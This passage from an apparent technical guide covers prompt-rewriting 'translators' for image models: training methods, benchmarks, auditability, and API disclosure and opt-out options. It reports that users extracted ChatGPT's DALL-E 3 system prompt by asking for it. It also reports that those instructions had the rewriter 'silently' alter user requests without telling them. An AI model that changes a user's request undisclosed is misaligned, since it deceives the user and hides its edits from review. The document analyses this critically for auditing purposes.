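The simplest way around the limit is to give the image model the user's picture as well as the revised prompt. The image then depends on the request through more than text, so the inequality no longer applies. Typically, an encoder turns the reference picture into a grid of numbers, which the network that makes the new picture can use at every step, along with the encoded prompt. The translator can then write "the child in the reference photo, wearing a spacesuit" without having to describe the child's face.

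The text still has to specify what to keep from a reference photograph. The photograph may contain a child's face, the kitchen behind it and the yellow light from a lamp, and nothing in the pixels marks which of these the user wants. For a series of edits, it would be better to send the original photograph each time along with the latest version, because otherwise the system can't restore a detail that an earlier step lost.

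In most current systems, reference pictures also lose some fine detail because a network called a variational autoencoder compresses them. *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that removing this network and generating pixels directly eliminates the bottleneck, but also removes useful guidance about the picture's structure, and quality falls. The paper's remedy is to have the model first predict visual features one after another, as it would words, and then generate the pixels. So a design without a written prompt may still have an intermediate stage, in this case made of image features that a person can't read.

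### Training the language model and image model together

*Think-Then-Generate* reports that when a language model serves as the text encoder, developers usually keep it frozen while they train the rest of the system, so it encodes the words of a request without working out what they imply. For example, the editing version of Qwen-Image, an open image model, was asked to show an ice cream after time in the sun and drew it in sunlight but unmelted.

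The researchers changed this in two stages. They first collected 7,000 prompts that require background knowledge, such as a request for the traditional food of the Dragon Boat Festival. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote its reasoning and then a refined prompt. The team trained Qwen-Image's language model to imitate these examples, so one model now both rewrites the prompt and encodes the result for the image-generating network.

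This stage teaches the language model to write plausible prompts, but it gives no information about which ones produce good pictures. The second stage, Dual-GRPO, supplies that. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how they compare. For each request, the language model writes J different rewrites, and the image network makes K pictures from each. Another model scores how well each picture matches the meaning of the original request. A rewrite's reward is the average score of its K pictures, and the system compares it with the other rewrites:

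**advantage of a rewrite = (its reward − mean reward of the J rewrites) / standard deviation of those rewards**

Suppose five rewrites receive rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best rewrite has an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4. Training makes the best rewrite more likely and the worst less likely. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes gradual.

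The image network learns from the same pictures, but each picture is compared only with the others among the K made from the same rewrite. The reward combines how attractive and physically consistent the picture is with how well it matches the request. The network would normally turn the same noise into the same picture, so the method adds randomness during generation to produce different pictures to compare.

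The paper tested each stage on WISE, a set of 1,000 prompts that need cultural or scientific knowledge, and T2I-ReasonBench, a set of 800 prompts on idioms, text design, named things and science.

| System | WISE score | T2I-ReasonBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, plain request | 0.61 | 57.8 |
| Told to reason first, no training | 0.65 | 60.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.70 | 66.9 |
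| Imitation only | 0.74 | 66.1 |
| Both stages | 0.79 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 78.7 |

Both stages help. The paper's claim that the result is nearly on par with GPT-4o holds for WISE, but on T2I-ReasonBench the gap is still more than ten points. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the original Qwen-Image with prompts written by Gemini 2.5 itself. Without it, the table can't show how much of the gain comes from training the two models together and how much from better prompts.

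For typed requests, this design is still limited to the information that words can carry. As *Think-Then-Generate* describes it, the language model writes text and then encodes that text for the image network. The design does make those words more usable to this particular image network.

The same training also improved editing, where the model receives a reference picture. The score rose from 56.5 to 68.7 on UniREditBench, and from 8.9 to 23.9 on RISEBench, a harder test of reasoning about time, cause, space and logic. The original editing model also received the reference pictures but scored low, which shows that passing the picture along isn't enough when the system has to work out how the picture should change.

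### Moving the translator into the text encoder

Abdulrahman and colleagues went further by removing the written prompt. Their retrained text encoder, described earlier, could nearly replace a translator on prompts that need detail, but not on prompts that need inference. Their measurement method and their findings inside the encoder bear on whether hidden numbers can replace readable text.

For each test prompt in the comparison, every version of the system makes one image from the same seed. The plain prompt, the translator's rewrite and the retrained encoder therefore start from the same noise, and differences between the pictures come from what each version passes to the image network. The judge checks each picture against the requirements of the original prompt, without access to the rewrite, so the score falls if the translator drops or changes something the user asked for.

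Additions don't lower the score, however, because the judge is told not to penalize extra objects or a change of style unless a requirement mentions them. The translator's instructions forbid it to invent scene details, yet for "a cherry tree in winter" it added light snow and a possibly overcast sky. The encoder then learned to imitate rewrites like this one.

Written out, the main training objective is:

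**loss = average over steps of w × ‖v(x, plain prompt) − v(x, rewritten prompt)‖²**

Here x is the current noisy image, v is the direction in which the image network would change it, and w is the weight of that step. The encoder being trained processes the plain prompt, and a slowly updated copy of it processes the rewritten prompt. The noisy images come from the run that uses the plain prompt, so the encoder learns to correct the mistakes it actually makes.

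On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this objective alone recovered 93% of the translator's gain on prompts needing detail but only 20% on prompts needing inference. Adding the spare positions after the prompt raised the share recovered on inference prompts to 41%.

The retrained encoder also works with a translator. Given rewritten prompts, it scored 53.0 on the inference tests, while the original encoder scored 50.8 with the same rewrites. Without a translator, the user's words go directly to the encoder, so no intermediate text can drop part of them. But this design handles only text, so it doesn't help with the child's face.

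### Native generation

Native image generation removes the step that causes the trouble with faces. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced that the company had built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it trained on "the joint distribution of online images and text". A model of this kind treats text and pictures as one long sequence and predicts each piece from everything before it:

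**p(sequence) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2 | piece 1) × p(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …**

When the model starts a new picture, the earlier pieces it works from can include the user's words, an uploaded photograph and previous versions of the image, so it doesn't need to describe the photograph in words first.

The most technical account in the announcement appears in a sample picture of notes on a whiteboard. The notes propose to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer", a single network that predicts a sequence piece by piece. They list a drawback, "varying bit-rate across modalities", the same mismatch as between 1,660 bits and 25 million. The suggested fix is to model compressed versions of images and add a powerful decoder. A diagram runs from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels.

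An image compressed this way can still carry much more information than a prompt. OpenAI says its earlier GPT Image models use 4,160 tokens for a high-quality square image. If each token had 16,384 possible values, an assumed figure, the image would hold up to about 58,000 bits, which is a small fraction of the bits in the raw pixels but 35 times the capacity of the 100-token prompt.

The whiteboard diagram appears in a sample picture, and OpenAI's other documents leave the details of the design unclear. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls the system "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasts it with DALL-E, a diffusion model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reported that the best outside guess was a first pass by GPT-4o followed by a diffusion stage, which would fit the diagram. The addendum also says that the chat model triggers image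 generation through a tool call, and that classifiers can then block the prompt. A system with native image generation can therefore still use a written prompt, but the addendum doesn't say how much of the conversation reaches the image generator by other means. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, the 2026 successor, uses diffusion, autoregression or both.

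In a post, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with about 5 to 8. It also showed a cat that stayed recognizably the same through several edits, from a photograph to a video game's menu screen. Many of the samples are the best of several attempts, up to about 16 in one case, and the post gives no benchmark scores.

The programmer Simon Willison uploaded a selfie to ChatGPT and asked it to add a bear. The face in the result was clearly his, a likeness that a text description would have been very unlikely to produce. But the model garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and added a second visible earbud.

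Benchmarks don't show that native generation is better in general. In the WISE results in *Think-Then-Generate*, GPT-4o scored 0.80, but two open models that combine language and images, Janus-Pro-7B and HunyuanImage-3.0, scored 0.35 and 0.58, both below the plain Qwen-Image at 0.61. These models also differ in size and training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of design. WISE consists of typed prompts, so it doesn't test native generation's advantage with uploaded pictures.

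### What a reviewer can still read

Each design leaves a different record of what guided the picture.

| Design | What guides the picture | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Translator, text only | Revised prompt and settings | All of it |
| Translator plus reference pictures | Revised prompt, settings and encoded pictures | The prompt and the pictures, but not which features the model used |
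| *Think-Then-Generate* | Encoded text from a jointly trained language model | The rewritten prompt, whose effect may have shifted in training |
| Retrained encoder | Numbers computed from the plain prompt | The user's own words, but not what the encoder added |
| Native generation | Potentially the whole conversation, including pictures | The conversation, and any prompt in a tool call, but not the model's internal state |

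With this design, the log may not show what the system added to the request. When a translator adds snow to the cherry tree, the word "snow" appears in the revised prompt, and anyone who reads it can object. A retrained encoder may add the same snow while the log contains only "a cherry tree in winter".

Researchers can learn something about such hidden numbers, but it takes effort. Abdulrahman and colleagues compared the contents of the encoder's spare positions with the words that the translator had added to 50 prompts. On inference prompts, the closest match was the right one 23.5% of the time with Stable Diffusion and 41.6% with FLUX.2 klein, against 2% by chance. The image network is clearly using this information, because FLUX.2 klein's inference score was 9.1 points lower when they filled those positions with contents from another prompt than when they filled them with the original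 encoder's output.

Reading it is much harder. Resetting all 96 positions raised the error in the network's direction by 21.5%, but resetting any group of eight raised it by less than 1.5%. The information is spread out and partly duplicated, so a reviewer can't look for a single position that means "snow". Even the best of these methods picks the right rewrite from a list of 50 less than half the time.

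*Think-Then-Generate* may still have this problem, even though its language model writes a prompt in words. Dual-GRPO rewards that model for the resulting pictures, not for describing them clearly, so over time a phrase could come to produce an effect that a human reader wouldn't expect. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this less likely. The researchers checked that the language model's encodings stayed in roughly the same place after the imitation stage, but the two models only began to change together after that.

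Even a readable prompt doesn't fully explain a picture, because the result also depends on the seed and on how the image model renders the prompt, including any mistakes it makes. Interconnects argues that having two models made some faults harder to trace, such as elephants appearing in pictures when the user had asked for none. With a single model, developers can train the whole system to behave correctly without working out whether the prompt or the image model caused a fault.

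That is a good argument about control, and a company with full access to its own model may reasonably prefer the single design. It is less helpful to a customer or outside auditor who can't retrain anything. The information limit of a text-only system is useful to them, because anything in the picture that depends on the user's request must have come through the revised prompt and settings. Suppose a user mentions their nationality earlier in a ChatGPT conversation, and the generated people seem to match it. The auditor can check whether the revised prompt mentions nationality or anything that suggests it. If it doesn't, and no other setting could have carried the information, the match came from the image model's general tendencies or from chance. The auditor can't conclude this with a native system, because the image generator may have had access to the whole conversation.

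## Writing and training the model that rewrites requests

Any capable language model can rewrite image requests if a developer gives it suitable instructions. Some developers also train the model based on the images its prompts produce. Working on the instructions first makes sense because changing them takes almost no effort, while training can take hundreds of thousands of images.

### Writing the instructions

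A workable order is:

1. List what the translator must preserve: the objects, how many there are, which color belongs to which object, their positions, any words in quotation marks, and anything the user has excluded. The 24 "key points" in *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, make a good checklist. They include things that are easy to forget, such as what a pronoun refers to and whether "wearing red" applies to all five people.
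2. Decide what the translator may add. Facts that the request implies are usually safe, such as bare branches on a cherry tree in winter. Lighting and camera angle are matters of taste. Extra objects, people and settings are riskier, so the instructions should state whether the translator may add them.
3. Fix the output format. If the translator writes "Here's an improved version" before the prompt, those words may reach the image model too. With a structured message and a named field for the prompt, software can extract the right text and reject malformed replies.
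4. Choose the settings. The developer picks defaults for size, quality and number of images, and decides which of these the translator can change. A request for a banner should affect the shape of the picture as well as its description.
5. Test with requests that cover every item on the first list, including some that are already clear and should come back almost unchanged. Comparing the two texts is cheap and catches many errors before anyone generates an image.

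### One request, three rewrites

This example is the author's own illustration, not output from a real system. The request is: *A poster for our bake sale: three cupcakes on a blue plate, a whisk to the left of the plate, "Bake Sale Friday" at the top, no people.*

| Revised prompt | Effect on the request |
|---|---|
| A poster with "Bake Sale Friday" in large, clear letters across the top. Below the words, exactly three cupcakes sit on one blue plate. A metal whisk lies to the left of the plate. The plate, cupcakes and whisk are the only objects, on a plain background. | Keeps every requirement. Adds the style of the letters, the whisk's material and a plain background. |
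| A warm, vintage bakery poster. A smiling baker holds out a tray of pastel cupcakes in golden morning light, with "Bake Sale This Friday!" in elegant script. | Adds a person despite the exclusion. Loses the count, the plate, the whisk and the position of the words, and changes the wording. |
| A poster with "Bake Sale Friday" at the top. Three blue cupcakes sit on a plate, with a whisk on the left side of the picture. No people. | Moves the blue from the plate to the cupcakes. Places the whisk relative to the picture instead of the plate. |

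The baker is easy to spot, but the blue cupcakes are a more serious problem in practice because that prompt contains nearly every important word of the request and would pass a simple keyword check. To catch the mistake, a tester has to verify which object is blue and what the whisk is to the left of.

The good rewrite leaves out the word "people" on purpose. Image models often draw things that a prompt merely mentions, so it can be safer to describe a scene that has no room for a person. But someone who searches the revised prompt for the exclusion won't find it, so the system should keep the original request for later checks.

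If the user then asks for four cupcakes, the translator should change "three" to "four" and leave everything else alone.

### ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3

The best-documented instructions from a real product are those that ChatGPT used for DALL-E 3 in 2023, which are separate from the sample instructions in OpenAI's paper on captions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published the full text, which users could get by asking ChatGPT. OpenAI never confirmed that the text was authentic, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) independently extracted the text and published many of the prompts that ChatGPT wrote.

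The translator's output was a tool call with fields for prompts, size and seeds. If the user didn't specify a number of images, the translator wrote four prompts that differed as much as possible. Each prompt had to start with the type of image, such as a photo or watercolor. Images were square by default, wide for wide scenes and tall for full-body portraits.

To change an earlier picture, the translator had to reuse that picture's seed and work the change into the old prompt instead of just making the prompt longer. When Willison asked for bow ties on a Muppet pelican and a Muppet walrus, ChatGPT added only the bow ties to the previous prompt and sent it with the same seed. The new picture was very similar but also had a top hat. The prompt didn't mention a hat, so the image model must have added it.

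The instructions called for a paragraph of "more than 3 sentences" that described every part of the image in concrete detail, but none of the 17 revised prompts in Willison's post has more than three sentences. OpenAI may have changed the wording between the two publications, or the translator may have failed to follow a clear rule.

The language rule was to translate any description that wasn't in English, with no exception for words that should appear in the picture. The Decoder warned that translation could introduce errors and suggested writing prompts in English.

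The rules about people were much longer. The translator had to specify each person's descent and gender, an obvious source of traits the user didn't request. One rule prohibited images of public figures and required the translator to suggest other ideas instead. Another required it to replace their names "silently" with generic descriptions, such as "politician" for a president, even if the user had asked for the prompt to stay unchanged. These two rules conflict, and under the second one the user wouldn't learn that the prompt had changed.

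For artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, the translator had to replace the name with three adjectives, a movement or era, and the artist's main medium. It could name older artists such as Van Gogh, but a later rule required it to replace the name of any creative professional, which would include him.

Most of the text deals with company policy and added detail. It has rules for preserving the number of people and the user's general intent, but none for preserving colors, positions or quoted words. Its length may also be a problem. *Boogu-Image-0.1* argues that very long instructions cause a model to lose track of the ones that matter for a particular request, and instead uses separate "skills" for counting, infographics, reasoning, unsafe requests and text in pictures. The clearest gains were in infographics and text.

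### How freely to rewrite

*PromptSMC* (Lian, Zhao and Schön, 2026) compared three levels of freedom. Its method generates four candidate images at once. At intervals during denoising, a scoring model called ImageReward estimates how well each unfinished image matches the original request, and the program tends to copy strong candidates and drop weak ones. Identical copies with the same prompt would develop into identical images, so a language model rewrites the prompt for the extra copies.

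The minimal instruction was to "Rephrase without changing meaning or adding details." The extensive one described the model as an expert and asked for a more detailed prompt that kept the original intent. The constrained one prohibited changing objects, counts, colors or spatial relationships, or adding objects or attributes. It allowed changes to "only wording and photographic presentation". With all three, the model also had to avoid inventing a setting and return the result in a fixed format with one field.

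The team tested these on 120 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colors and positions.

| Instruction | GenEval score | ImageReward | Average length in words | Duplicate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.727 | 1.300 | 8 | 100% |
| Minimal | 0.731 | 1.347 | 10 | 68% |
| Extensive | 0.758 | 1.360 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Constrained | 0.788 | 1.368 | 21 | 5% |

The constrained instruction did best, with less than half as many words as the extensive one. But each score comes from only 480 images, so the three-point gap between the two could be chance. The result for the minimal instruction is weak evidence about light rewriting in an ordinary product, because this method needs varied prompts and the minimal instruction mostly produced duplicates.

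In a more ordinary setup, with one constrained rewrite before generation, Stable Diffusion 3's score on the full benchmark rose only from 0.721 to 0.738. Selecting among candidates without rewriting raised it to 0.757, and the complete method raised it to 0.790. Most of the improvement therefore came from selection and repeated rewriting, not from a better first prompt.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* makes the general case for restraint under the heading "A Translator, Not an Enhancer". It argues that a rewriter should act as a translator, intervening only when the user's intent is unclear, rather than as an enhancer that expands every prompt. The developers complain that many existing rewriters produce long prompts with invented details that drift from the request.

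Their evidence supports using a translator more than it supports restraint. On a benchmark with Chinese prompts, adding their translator to the base model raised the score for creativity from 48.6 to 56.7 and the score for matching the prompt from 52.9 to 56.0. The score for image quality barely changed, from 50.4 to 50.6. They didn't compare this translator with one that expands everything, which would test restraint directly. Their showcase example turns "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a chalkboard design with a shopping cart, a rocket and an attribution footer. The request was vague enough to justify some intervention, but these additions look a lot like enhancement.

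### Training on the resulting pictures

Instructions can't cover how a particular image model will respond to every phrase, but training can teach the translator some of this. For each request, the translator writes several prompts and the image model draws pictures from them. A judge compares the pictures with the original request, and training makes the translator more likely to write the better prompts, while the image model stays frozen.

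In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), Chen, Pan and colleagues trained a translator this way at TikTok. The translator rewrote each request five times, and an image model made one picture from each rewrite. A judging model compared every pair of pictures in both orders, which should offset any preference for the first picture shown. For each criterion, the preferred picture gained a point and the other lost one. The rewrites with the highest and lowest totals became the chosen and rejected examples.

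The team used direct preference optimization, or DPO, to learn from these pairs. Let p be the probability that the translator in training gives to a rewrite, and let q be the probability from a frozen copy saved at the start of the round:

**loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/q(rejected))])**

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in p. At the start of training, p equals q, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen rewrite and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

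Each of the six rounds used 10,000 prompts, and together they produced about 300,000 pictures. The researchers preferred comparing images to scoring them one at a time because they found single-image scores too noisy. Tencent's team got good results from single-image scores, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to settle which approach is better.

*PromptEnhancer* first trains the rewriting model to imitate good examples. The team used short captions of existing images as stand-ins for user requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several detailed versions of each. After automatic filtering, annotators compared pictures made from the remaining versions and picked the best. This produced 485,119 examples.

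Two of the instructions to Gemini contradict each other, which would be easy to miss in a long list of rules. One tells it to assume a photographic style if the request doesn't mention a style, and the other tells it not to assume a photo unless the request specifies one.

The examples also include reasoning, but it is written from the finished prompt, under instructions to give a thought process that would lead to it. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the translator's logged reasoning as the real explanation for a prompt.

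The next stage uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with eight rewrites per request. A model called AlignEvaluator scores each picture against the 24 key points, which cover topics such as negation, counting, materials, hand positions and text layout. This makes the reward more specific than a general rating of how well the picture fits.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, address rewrites that read well but lead to faulty pictures. Asked to expand "a glass of water turned upside down", a language model may fluently describe water hanging in midair. Their system, FaithRewriter, prepares its training examples as follows:

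1. A language model rewrites the request without seeing any image.
2. An image model draws the result, which the researchers call a visual anchor.
3. A model that accepts images looks for a clear fault in one of six categories: spatial layout, attributes attached to the wrong object, physics, counting and geometry, missing or unwanted objects, and implied concepts. If there is no clear fault, the system discards the example.
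4. That model identifies the words that caused the fault and revises the prompt.
5. The image model draws the revised prompt, and a judge checks that the fault is gone, the original request is intact and no new errors have appeared.

Only 35% to 45% of the initial requests remain after this process. The translator first learns to imitate the corrected prompts, then to prefer each one to the faulty rewrite through DPO. Using the user's short request as the rejected example would have been simpler but could have taught the translator to favor longer prompts. The finished translator works from text alone, so users don't wait for the extra pictures.

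| Translator | What the training rewards | Image model | Test | Without translator | With translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Pan and colleagues | Image quality, match to the request, and correct counts, positions and attributes | FLUX.1 dev | GenEval | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Same method | Same | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Same method | Same | Janus-Pro | GenEval | 0.79 | 0.68 |
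| *PromptEnhancer* | 24 key points | HunyuanImage 2.1 | The team's own benchmark | – | 5.1 points higher on average |
| FaithRewriter | Corrected prompts over faulty ones | Qwen-Image | The team's own benchmark | 62.1 | 74.8 |
| Same translator | Same | FLUX.1 dev | The team's own benchmark | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Same translator | Same | Qwen-Image | GenEval | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The largest gains should be discounted somewhat, because Tencent's benchmark covers the same 24 points as its reward, and FaithRewriter's covers the same six kinds of fault that its training targets. On GenEval, FaithRewriter gained only two points. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the Tencent work, reports improvements on several image models, which makes it less likely that the translator simply learned the quirks of one.

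GenEval has problems too. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that GPT-Image-2 ranked first among six models in human preference but only in the middle on GenEval. One configuration of the paper's own model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger released model scored 0.85.

Average scores also don't show which abilities rewriting improves and which it worsens. Tencent's translator raised the score for counting by 15.0 points and for resemblance, such as a lake shaped like a guitar, by 17.3, but lowered the score for placing text where the user asked by 0.7. In the TikTok study, correct positions with FLUX.1 dev rose from 22% to 58%, but correct counts with Janus-Pro fell from 59% to 38%. The researchers suspect that Janus-Pro had overfitted to GenEval's wording, since the same kind of translator helped it on two other benchmarks.

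Good instructions alone provide part of the gain. With detailed instructions and a few examples, an untrained translator raised FLUX.1 dev's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.74, close to half the improvement from full training. But the result depends on the language model. On FaithRewriter's benchmark, an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters lowered Qwen-Image's score to 55.0, from 62.1 with the user's own words.

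An image model may not need its own translator, although Boogu's developers argue that it does. Chen, Pan and colleagues found that a translator trained with Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised FLUX.1 schnell's score to 0.79, while one trained with FLUX.1 schnell itself raised it to only 0.75. They suggest this is because most image models learned from similar captions. A developer who changes image models should therefore test the old translator before retraining it.

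### Inspecting the picture and trying again

All of these translators finish before the final picture exists. In *Generation Navigator*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model that sees each result and decides whether to stop, edit the picture, or start again with a new prompt. A separate reviewing model scores and critiques every picture. The system produces up to three pictures and delivers the one with the highest score.

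A pilot study supports leaving open the choice between editing a picture and starting again. When the researchers tried both options at each step, starting again gave a better result in 47% of cases and editing did in 39%, with the rest tied. A picture with one wrong color is worth editing, but starting again may be quicker if the layout is wrong.

Rewarding only the best picture would teach the model little about when to stop. The reward therefore covers the whole run:

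**reward = P + 0.25 × R − 0.025 × E + 0.1 × F**

P is the best score in the run and R is the score of the last picture, both on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the share of the optional extra turns that the model used, and F measures whether its output was in the correct format. Suppose the pictures in one run score 0.6 and 0.9, while those in another score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The best pictures are equally good, but with correct formatting the first run receives about 1.21 and the second 1.10.

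With FLUX.2 klein 9B as the image model, accuracy on T2I-ReasonBench rose from 57.7% for a single attempt to 79.1%. The WISE score rose from 0.61 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 for *Think-Then-Generate*. The system also beat generating three pictures and keeping the best, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. Without the training on whole runs, the same language model reached 73.0% on T2I-ReasonBench, so most of the improvement seems to come from having the loop.

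The system is slow and tends to interfere with clear prompts. With a smaller reviewing model, the full system took 52.5 seconds per request and reached 77.4%. A version that skips the written reasoning took 21.7 seconds and reached 76.0%, which is probably a better tradeoff for most products. On GenEval's short, simple prompts, both the untrained agent and a version trained only to imitate examples did worse than a single attempt, but reinforcement learning fixed this. These results are better evidence for leaving clear prompts alone than Boogu's own.

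### How rewrites go wrong, and how to tell

Invented details are the easiest fault to find, because the revised prompt contains a noun that the request neither mentions nor implies. When Willison asked for "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1", three of ChatGPT's four prompts added yachts. The yachts suit Monaco and do little harm. In one of FaithRewriter's test cases, the request described an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", and an ordinary rewrite led to a picture with an actual coffee table.

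Dropped requirements are harder to notice because nothing in the text looks out of place. Only one of the four pelican prompts has the bird watching the race. Two put the race in the background, and another has it "happening behind" the pelican, which is close to the opposite of the request.

The judge in Chen, Pan and colleagues' study breaks "four apples on a table" into separate questions: whether there are four apples, whether there is a table, and whether the apples are on it. A developer can check the revised prompt against such questions before generating an image. If the prompt doesn't contain the answer to one of them, the translator has probably dropped a requirement.

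Drift from the user's requests builds up over several turns, and each step can look reasonable. Willison asked ChatGPT for more images like the first of its four pelicans, which was a photo. ChatGPT then wrote four prompts for photos, and four more when he added a walrus. When he asked for Muppets, two of the four prompts switched to illustrations, although he hadn't withdrawn his preference for photos. Detecting this requires comparing each new prompt with everything the user has asked for so far, because comparing it with the latest message alone would miss the change.

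Drift can also happen during training. In the TikTok study, the translator turned the request "city skyline in visual novel" into a vibrant cityscape after one round, and into a futuristic city at dusk with neon lights, dialogue bubbles and character sprites by the fourth. The reward was meant to favor faithfulness, but a judge that checks only whether the requested things are present is unlikely to penalize added details. Average prompt length rose steadily over the rounds, which is a useful warning sign. After the sixth round, image quality and attractiveness began to fall even though the match to the request kept improving.

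Rewarding the model for attractive pictures makes the problem worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues trained a second translator, adding a reward for aesthetics, and compared both translators with DALL-E 3, using FLUX.1 schnell to make the pictures. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the figures are the share won.

| Prompt | Aesthetics | Match to the request | Average, including image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
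| User's own words | 0.314 | 0.419 | 0.401 |
| General translator | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.510 |
| Translator with aesthetics reward | 0.818 | 0.424 | 0.579 |

The aesthetics reward removed nearly all of the improvement in matching the request, often because the translator added objects and ornament that drew attention away from the main subject. Yet this translator has the highest average, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose it.

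## Finding out, and overriding, what the language model sent

Someone who sees only the request and the picture usually can't tell whether a language model rewrote the request. How much they can find out depends mostly on the interface. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited the rewriting step in three commercial systems. They point out that developers can read revised prompts through the APIs but web users can't, and that users typically can't turn the rewriting off.

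### What the interfaces disclose

OpenAI's Responses API returns the revised prompt in its own field, so a developer can compare it with the request. The Image API takes a prompt directly, and its reference, *Images*, lists a field for the revised prompt with the note "Not returned by GPT image models." A developer using this API therefore can't tell whether nothing revised the prompt or OpenAI just didn't return the revision. Microsoft was clearer about its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a model there that doesn't return the field doesn't have the prompt revision feature.

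That rule doesn't hold everywhere. In April 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told developers in a guide that a chat model would revise each prompt and that the API would return the new text. Apidog's *Image Generations*, a copy of that guide, gives the example "A cat in a tree", which was rewritten as a description of a 3D render of a gray cat with green eyes in a suburban backyard. Urman and colleagues planned to include xAI in their audit, but around March 2026, before they could collect any data, the API began returning an empty string instead of the revised prompt. They describe xAI as still revising prompts, but the empty string doesn't show whether it does.

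Later documents don't settle the question. The reseller fal.ai, on its page for *Grok Imagine Image*, still describes the field as the enhanced prompt used to generate the image, but leaves it blank in the sample response. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated in November 2026, doesn't mention prompt revision.

Partial disclosure is easier to overlook. Google offered a prompt rewriter with Imagen, its earlier line of image models. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the API returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. An evaluator who tested long prompts would have received no record of the rewriting.

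The same guide has a sample request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes, and each picture has its own rewritten prompt. One prompt describes a tuxedo and the other a suit with a black jacket, and both add a bow tie. A researcher who saved only one rewritten prompt per request would have the wrong text for half the pictures.

OpenAI's API also returned no revised prompt when it refused a request, so Urman and colleagues have revised prompts for 8,808 of their 8,960 requests to DALL-E 3 and 8,855 of those to GPT-Image. The few missing cases aren't a random sample. If a translator turns an innocent request into one that a filter blocks, nobody outside the company can read the rewrite that caused the refusal.

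### Switching the rewriting off

The cleanest way to keep a language model from rewriting a prompt is to send the prompt directly to the image model. Users can be certain they are doing this when they run an open model on their own computer, and it is likely with OpenAI's Image API, for the reasons above.

The next best option is a switch that turns the rewriting off. Imagen had a true-or-false parameter for this. Rewriting was on by default, and Google Cloud cautioned that turning it off could make the pictures worse and less faithful to the prompt. Google's web console also had a button that showed the enhanced prompt before generation and let the user edit it. This is better than a field in the response, because the user can correct the prompt before paying for a picture. But Urman and colleagues report that they had no control over the rewriting when they used Imagen in March 2026, so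 the switch may not have been available in every way of accessing the model.

Some services still have a switch that turns off prompt rewriting. Cloudflare, which gives developers access to other companies' models, has an example for FLUX.2 flex that disables the rewriting, called prompt upsampling, to keep the prompt exactly as written.

Microsoft rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 on Azure and let no one disable or customize the rewriting. In Microsoft's example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Azure always returned the rewritten prompt, so developers could at least read it.

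| Route | Does a language model rewrite the prompt? | What the developer can read | Way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Yes, automatically | The revised prompt | Use the Image API instead |
| OpenAI, Image API with GPT Image models | OpenAI documents no rewriting | Settings and token counts, but no revised prompt | Already direct, as far as the documentation goes |
| xAI | Yes in 2025; unclear now | An empty field since about March 2026 | None documented |
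| FLUX.2 flex through Cloudflare | Optional | The developer's own prompt, if upsampling is off | Disable upsampling |
| Imagen on Google Cloud (history) | Yes, by default | The rewritten prompt, if the original had under 30 words | Set the switch to false |
| DALL-E 3 on Azure (history) | Yes, always | The revised prompt | None |

Developers who want a language model to revise the prompt, but also want to know what it sends, can call one themselves. They give it their own instructions, save its answer, and send that answer directly to the image model. This takes two calls instead of one, but the developer knows the instructions, the revised prompt and the name of each model, and can edit the prompt between calls.

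### Asking the chatbot to pass words unchanged

In a chat product, asking the language model to keep the user's wording may be the only option left. DALL-E 3 is a good historical test of this, because users could check the prompt that was sent in the revised-prompt field. In 2023, OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* told developers that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt and that they couldn't disable this, but could get close to their own wording by including instructions for the rewriter.

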